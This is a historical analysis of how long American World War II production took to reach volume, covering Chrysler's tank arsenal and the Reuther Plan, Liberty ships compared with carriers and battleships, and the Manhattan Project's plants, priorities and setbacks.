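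Volume production took much longer than the first tank. The plant had only 230 hourly workers when it finished that tank. It averaged fewer than 70 tanks a month until early December 1941, and about 330 a month from then until April 1942. The plant had built its first tank in seven months, while the average aircraft plant took eighteen to build its first aircraft. But it took 27 months to get from ground preparation to its record month, only four fewer than the average aircraft plant needed to reach full operation.

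This comparison is somewhat unfair to Chrysler. The plant was still growing, with a second assembly bay under construction from March 1942, and in July it switched from the M3 tank to the M4 Sherman without interrupting production. December 1942 was also an exceptional month, since the plant averaged only 551 tanks a month in 1943. By a less demanding standard, Chrysler reached volume production well before that December.

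Chrysler's choice of a new plant is weak evidence that converting its existing factories was impractical. Tanks needed a different layout and many more machine tools than cars, and carmakers argued that few of their buildings were large or strong enough for heavy military equipment. But Bos and Talbot also write that Chrysler had idle capacity, which it preferred to save for future cars. A government-owned plant also spared it the financial risk.

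### Would the Reuther Plan have worked?

The plan would almost certainly have missed its target. Five hundred fighters a day is about 12,500 a month, well above the country's wartime monthly peak of 9,113 military aircraft of all types. The gap in work would have been smaller, because fighters are lighter than bombers. Each fighter also needed an engine, and the plan's six months of preparation was about a quarter of the time engine factories took to convert.

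Even if Reuther's plan had worked, it would have produced too many fighters, which was its chief weakness according to the official history. By the autumn of 1940 the Air Corps and the British were short of bombers, while the United States had enough capacity to build fighters or could easily add it. Mass production on Reuther's scale would also have meant freezing a design, and according to the history, freezing the models of 1940 might have been disastrous.

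Wilson's more basic objection in *Debate; Reuther Plan* was that the plan did not specify the aircraft, the power of its engine or whether the engine would be air-cooled or liquid-cooled. Without these details, he argued, nobody could work out how many existing machines would suit the job.

Reuther's defenders have some good replies. He maintained that the industry could build bombers under the plan too, in smaller numbers, but the figure of 500 fighters a day drew all the attention. Mass production also didn't require a permanently frozen design. At Willow Run, Ford built bombers in blocks, finishing a set number of one version before introducing the next batch of changes. But the changes still took a lot of work. Wanek reports that 372 changes to the initial B-24 design took Ford 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling.

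The idea of pooling resources looks better in hindsight. General Echols of the Air Corps complained in January 1941 that General Motors, Ford and Chrysler wanted new facilities while smaller carmakers such as Willys-Overland had idle ones. After Pearl Harbor the companies formed the Automotive Council for War Production and shared patents and production methods through it. This was close to part of what Reuther had asked for, but it gave the union no share in management.

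Some writers see that share as the main issue. Socialist Project's *System Change, Class War, and the WW2 Economic Conversion Experience* emphasizes that labour's plans would have made it an equal partner with business and government. The companies' dislike of this helps explain why they refused to cooperate, and the plan could not have gone ahead without them. Their dislike doesn't show whether the plan was technically sound, since a board with union members would have had to wait for the same machinery as any other board.

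The best argument for the plan is that conversion would have started earlier. At the average of 23 months, an engine factory that began converting in January 1941 would have reached full production in December 1942, while one that began after the halt in car production would have reached it around the end of 1943. A smaller version of the plan, limited to engines and parts, could have put the partly idle tool and die makers to work on the slowest step a year sooner. It would have reduced car production somewhat, despite Reuther's promises, and the national shortage of machine tools would have slowed it. The new engine plants that the government was already financing would also have reduced the benefit. The smaller plan would probably still have brought some production forward by several months, but it would not have come close to 500 fighters a day.

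## Why did cargo ships come sooner than large warships?

In April 1941, American shipyards laid the keels of the *Patrick Henry*, the first Liberty cargo ship, and the *Essex*, the first of a new class of aircraft carrier, within two days of each other. The *Patrick Henry* was ready after eight months and the *Essex* after twenty. By the time the *Essex* entered service on December 31, 1942, the yards had delivered 544 Liberty ships.

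A Liberty ship was a plain, standard cargo vessel, about 440 feet long, that carried some 10,000 tons at 11 knots. It was quick to build largely because its builders chose a design that did without scarce parts. The Navy had first claim on those parts, so priority can't explain why the cargo ships came sooner.

### Two new yards for Britain

In 1940 German submarines were sinking British cargo ships faster than British yards could replace them. A British mission reached New York that autumn to order 60 ships, but found that existing American yards lacked room. On 20 December it signed contracts for two new yards, in Richmond, California, and South Portland, Maine, and for 30 ships from each (Bourneuf, *Workhorse of the Fleet*, 1990).

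Admiral Emory Land chaired the US Maritime Commission, the agency in charge of merchant shipbuilding. He had estimated in November that the first ship would take a year and all 60 would take two years. The first took ten months from the contract, and the last took about 23 months.

Land didn't want such ships for the United States. He thought they were fit only for an emergency, and he warned that starting more new yards would lead to waste and disappointing deliveries. Roosevelt overruled him and announced a programme of 200 ships on 3 January 1941.

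| Clock starts at | Months to first Liberty ship | Months to peak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt's announcement, 3 January 1941 | 12 | 28 |
| First contract, 14 March 1941 | 10 | 26 |
| First keel, 30 April 1941 | 8 | 24 |

(The first delivery was on 30 December 1941. The peak month was May 1943, with 120 ships, and the count runs to the middle of that month.)

The shipyards' ramp-up took sixteen or seventeen months, longer than the thirteen-month average for aircraft plants. The shipyards saved time before the ramp-up, delivering a first ship about ten months after the contract, while a new aircraft plant needed eighteen months from the start of construction to produce its first aircraft. Comparing the ramp-ups somewhat understates the shipyards' speed, because the aircraft figure is for single plants, while the shipyard figure covers a growing number of yards, from two delivering Liberty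 ships in December 1941 to fifteen in May 1943.

### Time to build a yard, time to build a ship

At Richmond, 115 days passed between the contract and the first keel, and another 196 before the builders delivered the ship. At the Bethlehem-Fairfield yard in Baltimore, which built the *Patrick Henry*, the figures were 47 and 244 days. The totals are close, at 311 days for Richmond and 291 for Baltimore, although Baltimore appears much faster at building a yard and much slower at building a ship.

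The split is somewhat arbitrary, because a company could lay a keel long before its yard was finished. The Baltimore builders did not lay keels on the third and fourth ways (the sloping platforms on which ships are assembled) until 21 June, or on the fifth until 15 July, according to the yard's ship list at Shipbuilding History. The unfinished yard probably accounted for some of the *Patrick Henry*'s 244 days. A large yard took longer to complete than the dates of the two first keels suggest. Land noted that Hog Island, the giant yard of the First World War, had needed twelve months for its 50 ways.

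Other new yards were slower still. The first three ships from Houston took 313 to 327 days from keel laying to delivery, according to Shipbuilding History's *Todd Houston Shipbuilding*.

The average then fell very quickly. These are Bourneuf's figures for all Liberty cargo ships completed in the month:

| Month | Ships completed | Average days from keel to delivery |
|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 2 | 236 |
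| March 1942 | 16 | 218 |
| June 1942 | 51 | 122 |
| September 1942 | 67 | 70 |
| December 1942 | 82 | 55 |
| May 1943 | 120 | 58 |
| December 1943 | 118 | 42 |
| August 1944 | 50 | 62 |
| December 1944 | 44 | 49 |

Almost all of the improvement came in 1942. The average then stayed above 50 days until the summer of 1943, although the established yards were probably still getting faster, because newer yards were delivering their first, slow ships. The second Richmond yard averaged 41 days over 351 ships. Walsh-Kaiser in Providence, which laid its first keel in June 1942, when other yards had already learned a good deal, averaged 209 days over eleven. (The Navy interrupted its work with orders for other vessels, which may account for part of this.)

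The fall in official building times also overstates how much faster the work became. The official count began when the yard laid the keel, so it excluded anything workers had built beforehand. Naval Gazing (2021), a naval history blog, puts the whole process in 1943 at about 85 days, made up of 35 days of fabrication, 40 on the ways and 10 of fitting out. As yards did more of the work before laying the keel, the official time fell even if the ship took just as long to build.

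Direct labour per ship fell by three-eighths, from about 600,000 hours for the first ships for Britain to 510,000 after 20 ships and eventually 375,000 at Richmond. The average time from keel laying to delivery of a Liberty ship fell much further, by more than four-fifths between December 1941 and December 1943. These figures cover different groups of ships, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the speed came from putting more people to work at once and from doing more before the keel was laid.

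### The ship that took less than five days

The *Robert E. Peary*, the most famous Liberty ship, is a poor guide to how long Liberty ships usually took to build. Workers at the second Richmond yard laid its keel at midnight on 7 November 1942, launched it 4 days, 15 hours and 26 minutes later, and delivered it on 15 November after three more days of fitting out. Maritime Reporter (2014) calls the build a publicity stunt, and no yard repeated it.

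Before timing began, the yard had assembled some 250,000 items into 97 large pieces. Cranes then lifted one piece into place every 69 minutes. The 84-ton midship deckhouse already had its clocks and signal flags. Workers had completed 152,000 feet of welding before the keel was laid and had 57,800 feet left, so the record time excludes 72 per cent of the welding. It also excludes the time spent planning the job, rolling the steel and building the engine.

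The *Peary* shows that assembly on the ways could be extremely quick if everything was ready beside them. The yards as a whole could not work like that. The 68 Liberty ships they delivered that month took an average of 56 days each, according to the Northern Advocate's *Shipbuilding Record* (1942).

### Where the speed came from

The engine was the main reason cargo ships came sooner. By 1941 good new ships had steam turbines, which turn much faster than a propeller should and so need large, precisely cut reduction gears. The Maritime Commission's engineers expected that, until at least the end of 1943, manufacturers would not make enough turbines and gears for both the Navy and the Commission's own better cargo ships. The planned expansion of those factories would cover only the growing demand from warships and tankers.

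The Liberty ship used a triple-expansion engine instead, in which the same steam drives three pistons in turn at falling pressure. The design dated from about 1880, and far more factories could make it. In January 1941, an Ohio company that had built few marine engines since 1922 took the contract for the 60 British engines. It delivered the first on 7 July and the last on 1 January 1942.

Even an old design needed a lot of preparation. British engine builders left many details to the judgement of experienced workmen, so American engineers had to expand 80 working drawings into about 550.

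The hull design also already existed. In January 1941 the Commission's staff quickly drew up an alternative with fewer curved plates, which would probably have been easier to build. Admiral Vickery, the vice chairman, rejected it because it was untested at sea and because the naval architects Gibbs & Cox were already redrawing the British ship for American yards.

Welding took more labour than riveting at first. The leaders of the British mission found that a welded ship needed less steel but more work than a riveted one. The first American ships took 600,000 hours of labour, when British yards were building comparable ships in 336,000. The mission's leaders chose welding partly because it would be easier to find enough workers. It also let the yards build large sections on the ground and join them on the slipways.

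Prefabrication spread the work beyond the shipyards. Land called the job "a contracting assembly proposition more than a shipbuilding proposition" and wanted yards near bridge builders and other makers of structural steel, who could cut and shape the parts. This reduced the need for experienced shipbuilders and shipyard machine tools, both of which he expected to run short. The American Bureau of Shipping, which approved the drawings, cut the number of plate thicknesses from 75 to 27, so the yards had fewer kinds of steel to order.

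Repetition then helped yards build faster, although it takes statistical studies to estimate how much of the gain came from learning. The first Richmond yard had been building its 30 ships for Britain for more than a year when it laid its first Liberty keel in May 1942, and its Liberty ships took an average of 48 days. Two new southern yards that started in July averaged about 80 and 83 days. Richmond may also have had better managers, so we can't attribute the whole difference to experience.

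The simple ship's drawback was its low speed. In July 1941 a newspaper article called the new vessels ideal targets for German dive-bombers. Commission officials agreed that 16 knots would be better, but replied that bombers had sunk much faster ships.

Land's estimates of November 1940 allow a rough comparison between simple ships and better ones. He expected 27 ways to produce 100 simple 10-knot ships a year, or 25 ways to produce 50 better ships with a speed of 15 or 16 knots. Both types would carry the same load. Multiplying ships per year by speed and dividing by the number of ways gives 37 for the simple ship and 31 for the better one, so the simple ship offered about a fifth more carrying capacity per way. The cost per unit of capacity was almost the same, and the first simple ship would arrive four months sooner. This calculation leaves out time in port, which would favour the slower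 ship, and safety, which would favour the faster one.

The Commission still disliked the Liberty ship's low speed. Once it was clear in late 1942 that there would be plenty of Liberty ships, the Commission began work on a 15-knot successor, according to Naval Gazing's *Victory Ships* (2022).

### The big ships of the Two-Ocean Navy Act

Roosevelt signed the Two-Ocean Navy Act on 19 July 1940, two months after he called for 50,000 aircraft. It authorized another 1,325,000 tons of warships, enough to enlarge the Navy by about 70 per cent. The Navy placed many of the large orders on 9 September. It had ordered the carrier *Essex* and the battleship *Missouri* a few weeks before the act, so the first carrier ordered under the act to enter service was the *Lexington*.

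| Ship | Ordered | Keel laid | Commissioned | Months from order | Months from keel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Essex*, carrier | 3 July 1940 | 28 April 1941 | 31 December 1942 | 30 | 20 |
| *Lexington*, carrier | 9 September 1940 | 15 July 1941 | 17 February 1943 | 29 | 19 |
| *Franklin*, carrier | 9 September 1940 | 7 December 1942 | 31 January 1944 | 41 | 14 |
| *Missouri*, battleship | 12 June 1940 | 6 January 1941 | 11 June 1944 | 48 | 41 |

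(A ship is commissioned when it formally enters naval service, which is a little later than delivery.)

The same yard in Newport News built the carriers *Essex* and *Franklin*. It built the *Franklin* six months faster, but the Navy waited eleven months longer for it after ordering it, because the yard did not lay the keel until 27 months after the order. The yard presumably had only a few slipways big enough for a carrier, and other ships were on them.

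The first carrier took two and a half times as long from keel to service as the *Patrick Henry*, but it weighed about eight times as much as an empty Liberty ship, so it was not especially slow for its size. The difference grew later. The *Franklin* took ten times as long as the average Liberty ship of December 1943, because by then the cargo yards had built the same ship well over a thousand times and the carrier yards had built only a few.

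More slipways alone would not have delivered large warships as soon as cargo ships. The *Essex* had turbines of 150,000 horsepower, sixty times the power of a Liberty ship's engine, and every shaft needed scarce reduction gears. Battleships also needed heavy armour, and the *Missouri*'s belt was about twelve inches thick. Only a few steelmakers had the presses and furnaces for such plates, so bridge companies could not make them. Skilled workers then had to fit guns, wiring, aiming equipment and machinery into crowded spaces where many trades got in one another's way. The *Essex* needed five months of work after its launch, compared with about ten days for a Liberty ship in 1943.

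(Totals of vessels hide all this. The Naval Historical Center's *Gearing Up for Victory* (1991) puts wartime launchings at 87,620 naval vessels, but the figure counts a landing craft the same as a battleship.)

The *Missouri* is a bad measure of how fast the United States could have built a battleship. The New York Navy Yard had finished the *Iowa*, a sister ship, 32 months after laying its keel, nine months less than the *Missouri* took. By 1942 the Navy needed carriers, escorts and landing craft more urgently, so it probably gave the *Missouri* lower priority.

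The seven battleships ordered under the act were the most ambitious orders of 1940, and none entered service. The Navy cancelled five of them, the *Montana* class, in July 1943 before laying any keels. It cancelled the *Illinois* in August 1945, when the ship was 22 per cent complete, and never finished the *Kentucky*. A lead time of four years was long enough for the Navy to change its mind about what it needed.

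### Ships that broke in two

Welding turned out to be seriously risky. In January 1943 the tanker *Schenectady*, which Kaiser's company had just finished in Oregon, broke almost in two while docked in calm water. TWI, a British welding institute, calls this the first catastrophic failure in the emergency programme. In March the Liberty ship *Thomas Hooker* came down hard on a wave in the Atlantic. The crew heard a noise like a gunshot, found cracks down both sides of the hull, and abandoned the ship the next day.

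A government board set up in April 1943 found that 970 of 4,694 welded merchant ships, about one in five, had suffered fractures. Most of the fractures were minor, and only 25 ships had a complete fracture of the main deck or the bottom. Eight of those ships were lost at sea, and 26 people died. These figures come from Docs Populi's *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality*, which argues Kaiser's side but takes them from the board.

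The Mariners' Museum's *brittle fracture when ships split in two* (2021) puts the number of Liberty ships that broke completely in two at 19, while other accounts put it at three. The higher figure may include ships that broke after the war.

People at the time had several explanations for the fractures. The *Thomas Hooker*'s captain blamed too little ballast, and the chief mate also blamed poor steel and an overly rigid hull. Many suspected the inexperienced welders. In 1946 the board attributed the fractures to notches and notch-sensitive steel. A notch is any sharp corner or flaw where stress concentrates, such as the square corner of a cargo hatch or a bad weld. Notch-sensitive steel cracks suddenly at a notch instead of stretching, and it cracks more easily in the cold, which is why nearly all the serious breaks in Liberty ships happened in the North Atlantic and North Pacific.

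The modern explanation is much the same but gives more weight to how cracks spread. A crack in a riveted hull tends to stop at the edge of a plate, but a welded hull is in effect one continuous piece of steel, so a crack can run all the way around the ship. The University of Cambridge's *Fracture*, an engineering summary, lists this as a cause, along with flaws left by inexperienced welders and steel that was not tough enough, especially when cold.

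Haste was therefore only part of the cause. Slower work by better welders would have left fewer flaws but would not have changed the steel. The steel and workmanship of a wartime tanker that broke in two in 1948 met the standards of the day, according to a covering letter to *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan* (Williams and Meyerson, 1949). When the government bought the steel, nobody recognized notch sensitivity as an important part of its quality.

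Speed did make the mistake harder to correct. The yards had delivered 807 Liberty ships by the end of March 1943, just before the board began its work, and they could not wait for its findings. Engineers had to alter ships already at sea. They reshaped hatch corners, changed the bilge keels and fitted crack arrestors, which were meant to stop a crack from spreading. In many ships, these were straps riveted over slots in the plating. The letter of 1949 describes this as only a defensive solution.

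Repairs also took ships out of service when they were badly needed. At the start of 1944, about 28 Russian-flagged ships were working in the cold waters around the Aleutians, and six of them, all Liberty ships, had to be laid up with cracks. But several American ships that had broken in two returned to service after repairs.

The yards also delivered ships with smaller problems. Bourneuf traces most of the serious trouble with the engines' main bearings to poor alignment by the builders, who cared more about delivering a ship quickly than about the time its crew might lose later. The *Star of Oregon*, launched a few hours after the *Patrick Henry*, had a bearing overheat during its trials in December 1941, lost its steering and ran aground. It passed its trials on the third attempt and sailed in January, but reached Los Angeles with a winch and two generators out of order. After repairs,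 it carried its first cargo to the Persian Gulf.

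## What did top priority buy the Manhattan Project, and what could it not speed up?

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took 34 months from the appointment of its military head to the first test explosion. Shipyards and aircraft factories mostly made things that had been built before, whereas the Manhattan Project had to order its factories before anyone knew how to make the product. Even so, its factories took about as long to start producing as an ordinary aircraft plant.

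An atomic bomb needs a material whose atoms split when neutrons hit them and give off more neutrons, which split further atoms in a *chain reaction*. Uranium-235 and plutonium both work. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so a plant has to sort the atoms by a tiny difference in weight. Plutonium forms inside a nuclear reactor (then called a pile) when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons, and chemists must extract it from the highly radioactive fuel.

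### From Einstein's letter to the test

Albert Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in August 1939 that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable and that Germany was probably working on them. An unofficial adviser brought the letter to the President on 11 October, and a government Uranium Committee met ten days later. Its first outlay, in February 1940, was $6,000, according to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), a Department of Energy history. The start was slow partly because American physicists were unused to thinking of their science as a weapon. The early push for government support came mostly from a small group of foreign-born physicists, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*.

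The work sped up after Britain's MAUD committee reported in July 1941 that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb and that one could be ready in about two years. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, took the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible but not to start production without permission. On 6 December 1941, the day before Pearl Harbor, Bush's deputy James Conant announced an "all out" effort, according to Smyth.

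On 17 September 1942 the Army appointed Leslie Groves, the engineer who was overseeing construction of the Pentagon, to lead the project. On 2 December a team under Enrico Fermi at the University of Chicago produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, at a power of half a watt. Roosevelt approved full-scale plants on 28 December. The project built its uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and its plutonium plants at Hanford, Washington, while a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs. Hanford's first reactor started up on 27 September 1944, and the project tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

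| Clock starts at | Months to first full-scale reactor | Months to bomb test |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter, August 1939 | 62 | 71 |
| "All out" effort, 6 December 1941 | 34 | 43 |
| Army appoints Groves, 17 September 1942 | 24 | 34 |
| Roosevelt approves full-scale plants, 28 December 1942 | 21 | 31 |
| Ground-breaking for the reactor's water plant, 27 August 1943 | 13 | 23 |

(The months are rounded, and Einstein's clock runs from the beginning of August.)

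The 34 months leave out much of the work that Groves inherited. Chemists had identified plutonium in February 1941, and university laboratories were already studying four ways to make bomb material. The 71 months include more than two years in which the government spent very little. The 31 months from Roosevelt's approval are probably the best measure of how fast such a project can go once money and authority are nearly unlimited, although the Army was already preparing the Oak Ridge site when he gave it.

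### Several routes at once

In May 1942 Bush's advisers compared the four methods and could not tell which was best. They recommended pushing all of them.

- The electromagnetic method sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more.
- Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas through a porous barrier, which the lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. A plant has to repeat this some 3,000 times.
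- A centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier molecules move outwards.
- A reactor makes plutonium.

The project's leaders dropped the centrifuge in November 1942 because Westinghouse's model kept breaking apart from vibration. They decided to skip pilot plants for the other three methods and go straight to full-scale ones, although they later built a pilot plant for plutonium.

The project's leaders also started building before the science was settled. On 1 December 1942, a day before Fermi showed that a chain reaction was possible, Groves told the chemical company DuPont to begin designing and building the plutonium plants. At Oak Ridge, contractors broke ground for Y-12, the electromagnetic plant, a month before the engineers agreed on its design. Groves told the Chicago scientists that even a wrong decision was better than none, and that they should pursue more than one reactor design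 if none stood out.

By the end of the war, the Manhattan Project had spent about $2.2 billion, more than half of what went into all the country's aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945. Historians usually put its peak workforce, in mid-1944, at about 125,000 to 130,000 people, most of whom were building its plants. About 50,000 people were living at Hanford that summer. The Army had first planned Oak Ridge for 13,000 residents, but 75,000 people lived there by September 1945.

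The money seems to have protected the schedule. Bush's report of December 1942 itemized $500 million of spending and said that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945. The final bill was more than four times as large, but the test came only sixteen days after the end of June. (Bush may not have meant the $500 million as the full cost, so the overrun may be smaller than it looks.)

### When did the project get top priority?

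Wartime factories filled their orders according to priority ratings, and the Manhattan Project's overall rating was not especially high for most of the war. Manhattan District (1947), the project's own history of its priorities, gives these dates:

| Date | What the project received |
|---|---|
| 25 July 1942 | Overall rating of AA-3 |
| 26 September 1942 | Power to give single orders an AAA rating |
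| 16 March 1943 | High urgency standing for machine tools |
| 22 March 1943 | Overall rating of AA-2X |
| 1 July 1944 | Overall rating of AA-1 |

Officials kept the project's overall priority rating level with that of other war construction to avoid attracting attention. But from 26 September 1942, nine days after Groves's appointment, the project could use an AAA rating, which outranked all the ordinary ones, for anything it could not otherwise get in time. In a 1965 interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Conant called this one of the project's turning points.

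Groves got it by bluffing, according to *Groves takes command*, on the Sciencemadness site. When the head of the War Production Board refused him, he threatened to tell the President that the project would have to be cancelled for lack of the board's support. (Gosling has Groves securing a higher rating within two days of his appointment. The board probably agreed then, and the formal grant followed a week later.)

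An AAA rating moved an order to the front of the queue, which helped only if a manufacturer could make the item. Electronic tubes, generators and regulators stayed scarce at Y-12 throughout its construction. Copper for the magnets was also scarce, so the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the coils. The worst delays came from equipment that did not work or that nobody yet knew how to make.

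### Rust in the magnets at Y-12

Y-12 separated uranium in "racetracks", large ovals of magnets with 96 vacuum tanks between them. In January 1943 Groves stunned the contractors by demanding that the first racetrack run by 1 July. They missed that date and a revised date of 1 November. *Construction of Building 9201-1 (Alpha 1)*, the plant's own history, reports that weeks went by with hardly a steady beam in any tank.

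Tanks leaked, welds failed and operators made mistakes, but the most serious fault was that the magnet coils were shorting out. When workers opened some of them in December, they found rust and other sediment in the cooling oil. The coils went back to the manufacturer for cleaning. The second racetrack started in mid-January 1944 and did little better. By the end of February it had made about 200 grams of material that was 12 per cent uranium-235, far from enough for a bomb. The first four racetracks did not all run together until April, four months late.

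A pilot plant for Y-12 would probably have exposed the dirty oil. But X-10, the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, took about nine months from ground-breaking to start-up. If a Y-12 pilot plant had taken as long, and the engineers had waited for it, they would have waited nine months to avoid a four-month delay. Skipping it looks like the right decision, even though Y-12's start-up went badly.

The job also grew after the contractors had started. In July 1943 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as estimated earlier, so Groves doubled the size of Y-12. As at Willow Run, some of the time went into the added work.

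### K-25's missing barrier

The gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, depended on its barrier, a thin metal membrane with millions of submicroscopic holes per square inch. The plant needed huge quantities of barrier material that could resist a very corrosive gas. When Roosevelt approved K-25, nobody could make barrier material that was good enough.

The project began preparing a barrier factory anyway. In April 1943 the Houdaille-Hershey company took on a new plant in Decatur, Illinois, to make the Norris-Adler barrier. By the autumn Kellex, the firm in charge of K-25, had found a more promising type that combined the Norris-Adler design with compressed nickel powder. Kellex preferred a delay to the risk of failure, and wanted to strip the unfinished factory and re-equip it for the new barrier. Harold Urey, who led the research at Columbia University, argued that dropping the old barrier would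 end any chance of gaseous diffusion helping to shorten the war. The Nuclear Museum describes both positions.

According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves sided with Kellex in January 1944, and workers stripped the factory. Lauchlin Currie, who worked on the barrier at Columbia, later told Voices of the Manhattan Project that they had started a plant "for a barrier that wouldn't work".

Urey turned out to be too pessimistic. K-25 started operating in February 1945, about 17 months after ground-breaking, according to the Historical Marker Project's *K-25 the Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, and it contributed to the uranium supply before the war ended. But he was partly right, because the plant never did the job its designers had first intended. In the late summer of 1943 the project had given up on producing nearly pure uranium-235 there and cut the target to about 50 per cent, and for a while even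 that looked too ambitious.

*Thermal diffusion*, which separates the atoms in tall pipes, or columns, that are hot on one side and cold on the other, helped to fill the gap. The Uranium Committee dismissed the method in 1940, and Bush and Conant turned it down in 1942 because they concluded it would take too long. Philip Abelson kept working on it for the Navy. In April 1944 Oppenheimer pointed out that Abelson's process could supply slightly enriched uranium to Y-12. Groves then gave a contractor ninety days to bring a plant with 2,142 columns into operation, twenty-one times as many as Abelson's plant had. The contractor did not finish until about March 1945, but completed sections were producing small amounts of enriched uranium before then.

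No single uranium plant could have supplied the bomb in time. Groves had paid for the enrichment methods as alternatives, but he used them in sequence. Thermal and gaseous diffusion enriched the uranium slightly, and Y-12 finished the enrichment. According to the Manhattan District's operating history of K-25, combining K-25 and Y-12 promised quicker success than relying on either alone.

### Xenon at Hanford

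DuPont began work on the site of Hanford's first reactor more than two months before X-10 ran. Building the reactor itself took from February to September 1944. For a time the main worry was the fuel. Each piece of uranium had to be sealed in an aluminium can, and many cans failed their vacuum tests because of bad welds.

The reactor started just after midnight on 27 September and ran well for about three hours. Then its power began to fall, and by the evening of the next day it had stopped. The following morning it started again, reached the same level, and faded once more.

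The cause was xenon-135, a gas that forms when uranium atoms split. It absorbed neutrons faster than the reactor could supply them, so the chain reaction stopped. The xenon then decayed, and the reaction could resume. X-10 had not revealed the problem, presumably because it ran at much lower power. Pilot plants are good at exposing problems like dirty oil, but they may miss effects that only matter at full scale.

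DuPont's caution saved the reactor, because the company had built in many extra fuel tubes over the objections of some scientists who thought this excessive. Filling them with uranium let the operators raise the power enough to overcome the xenon. They took out the first irradiated fuel on 25 December. A second reactor first ran with a full load on 17 December, according to a photograph caption in a Department of Energy history (2013).

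The xenon therefore cost at most three months, and probably less, because the fuel would have had to spend some time in the reactor anyway. Without the spare tubes the loss could have been much greater. The running reactor was too radioactive for anyone to repair many of its parts, and building a replacement at the same pace would have taken about seven months. (DuPont might have done better by altering the second reactor, which was about half built in July.)

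The extra tubes were a different kind of insurance from the parallel routes. DuPont included them in case something went wrong, without foreseeing the xenon, and they made the construction job larger and slightly slower.

### The gun that would not work for plutonium

Los Alamos first planned to set off both kinds of bomb with a gun. An artillery barrel would fire one piece of material into another, and together they would be large enough to explode. This method is fairly simple but slow by nuclear standards. If stray neutrons start the chain reaction while the pieces are still coming together, the pieces melt before they can explode properly.

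The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that plutonium left in a reactor would absorb neutrons and partly turn into plutonium-240, which emits neutrons spontaneously. Samples from the X-10 reactor reached Los Alamos in the spring of 1944 and confirmed this. On 17 July the project abandoned the gun-type plutonium bomb.

That left *implosion*, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it from all sides, fast enough that stray neutrons don't set off the reaction too early. The squeeze has to be almost perfectly even. Seth Neddermeyer had been testing the idea in relative obscurity because the ordnance division preferred the gun. Implosion gained standing in late 1943, when the mathematician John von Neumann showed its advantages. When the gun failed, Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion. The project approved a design in March 1945 and tested it in July, one day short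 of a year after abandoning the gun design.

The delay was probably much shorter than the year it appears to be, perhaps a couple of months at the end and possibly nothing. Plutonium did not arrive at Los Alamos in quantity until May 1945, and a gun bomb would have had to wait for it too. A gun bomb would also have needed more plutonium than an implosion bomb did.

There was never serious doubt that the gun-type uranium bomb would work. Los Alamos froze its design in February 1945 and saw no need to test it, but the bomb could not be completed until there was enough uranium.

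### What could overlap and what could not

With enough money the project could do a remarkable amount of work at the same time. It built rival plants side by side, designed bombs before it had anything to put in them, and had bomber crews practising with dummy bombs from September 1944. The plants themselves were quick:

| Plant | Clock starts at | Clock stops at | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-10, pilot reactor | Ground-breaking, February 1943 | First chain reaction, November 1943 | 9 |
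| Y-12, electromagnetic | Ground-breaking, February 1943 | First 200 grams, end of February 1944 | 12 |
| Hanford, first reactor | Ground-breaking, August 1943 | First irradiated fuel, December 1944 | 16 |
| K-25, gaseous diffusion | Ground-breaking, September 1943 | Start of operation, February 1945 | 17 |

The average new aircraft plant needed 18 months to deliver its first acceptable aircraft. This comparison makes the atomic plants look somewhat faster than they were, because their first output was far less usable material than a bomb needed. Their speed is still surprising, because nobody had built plants of these kinds before, while aircraft makers already knew how to build aircraft.

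Top priority could not eliminate any of the steps in producing plutonium. The first Hanford reactor started in September 1944, its first fuel came out in December, and Los Alamos received its first plutonium on 2 February 1945. Larger deliveries began in May, and the test followed in July, almost ten months after the reactor started, even with the highest priority in the country. The fuel had to be stored for several weeks while its radioactivity fell, and no priority rating could shorten that wait.

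The project also had to learn things in order. Los Alamos could not test Seaborg's warning about plutonium-240 until the X-10 reactor had made plutonium to measure. The engineers could not discover the xenon problem until they had a reactor of nearly full size. More physicists might have predicted either problem sooner, but the project could only be sure by building and running a reactor.

Labour shortages also forced the project to do some tasks one after another that could have overlapped. In the summer of 1943 DuPont was short of workers and final blueprints at Hanford, so it stopped work on the chemical separation plants and concentrated on the first reactor. This probably did little harm, because the first separation plants were ready by December 1944, just as the reactor produced fuel for them to process.

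### Did the crash programme work, or did it hit a floor?

Wellerstein writes in *The Manhattan Project*, an overview of the project's history, that people commonly regard it as one of the most successful mega-projects of the century, completed on an "unusually compressed timescale". Proposals for a government AI project often cite it for this reason. The evidence for this view is good but limited. Three unproven ways of making bomb material all eventually worked, and so did both bomb designs, within a few weeks of a date that Bush had given two and a half years earlier.

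But the project was also lucky in its physics. Fermi's measurements showed that a reactor would have more neutrons to spare than anyone had expected, which made the simpler water-cooled design possible. The neutrons from splitting uranium also came out quickly enough for an efficient explosion. If either result had gone the other way, the same money and priority might have produced a much later bomb or none. People also tend to remember the crash programmes that succeeded, so one famous success is little evidence of how often such programmes succeed.

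The bomb also came too late for its original purpose. According to *Manhattan*, the Army's official history (Jones 1985), the scientists at Los Alamos believed they were in "a desperate race with Germany". Germany surrendered on 7 May 1945, ten weeks before the first test. The Germans were barely closer to a bomb than they had been at the start of the war, but the Americans had not known that when they set the project's pace.

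Others may see the project as evidence of a floor, a minimum time that no amount of urgency could reduce. The forecasts give this some support:

| Forecast made | By | Bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| May 1941 | National Academy of Sciences committee | Not before 1945 |
| July 1941 | MAUD committee | About mid-1943 |
| March 1942 | Bush | 1944, if work was expedited |
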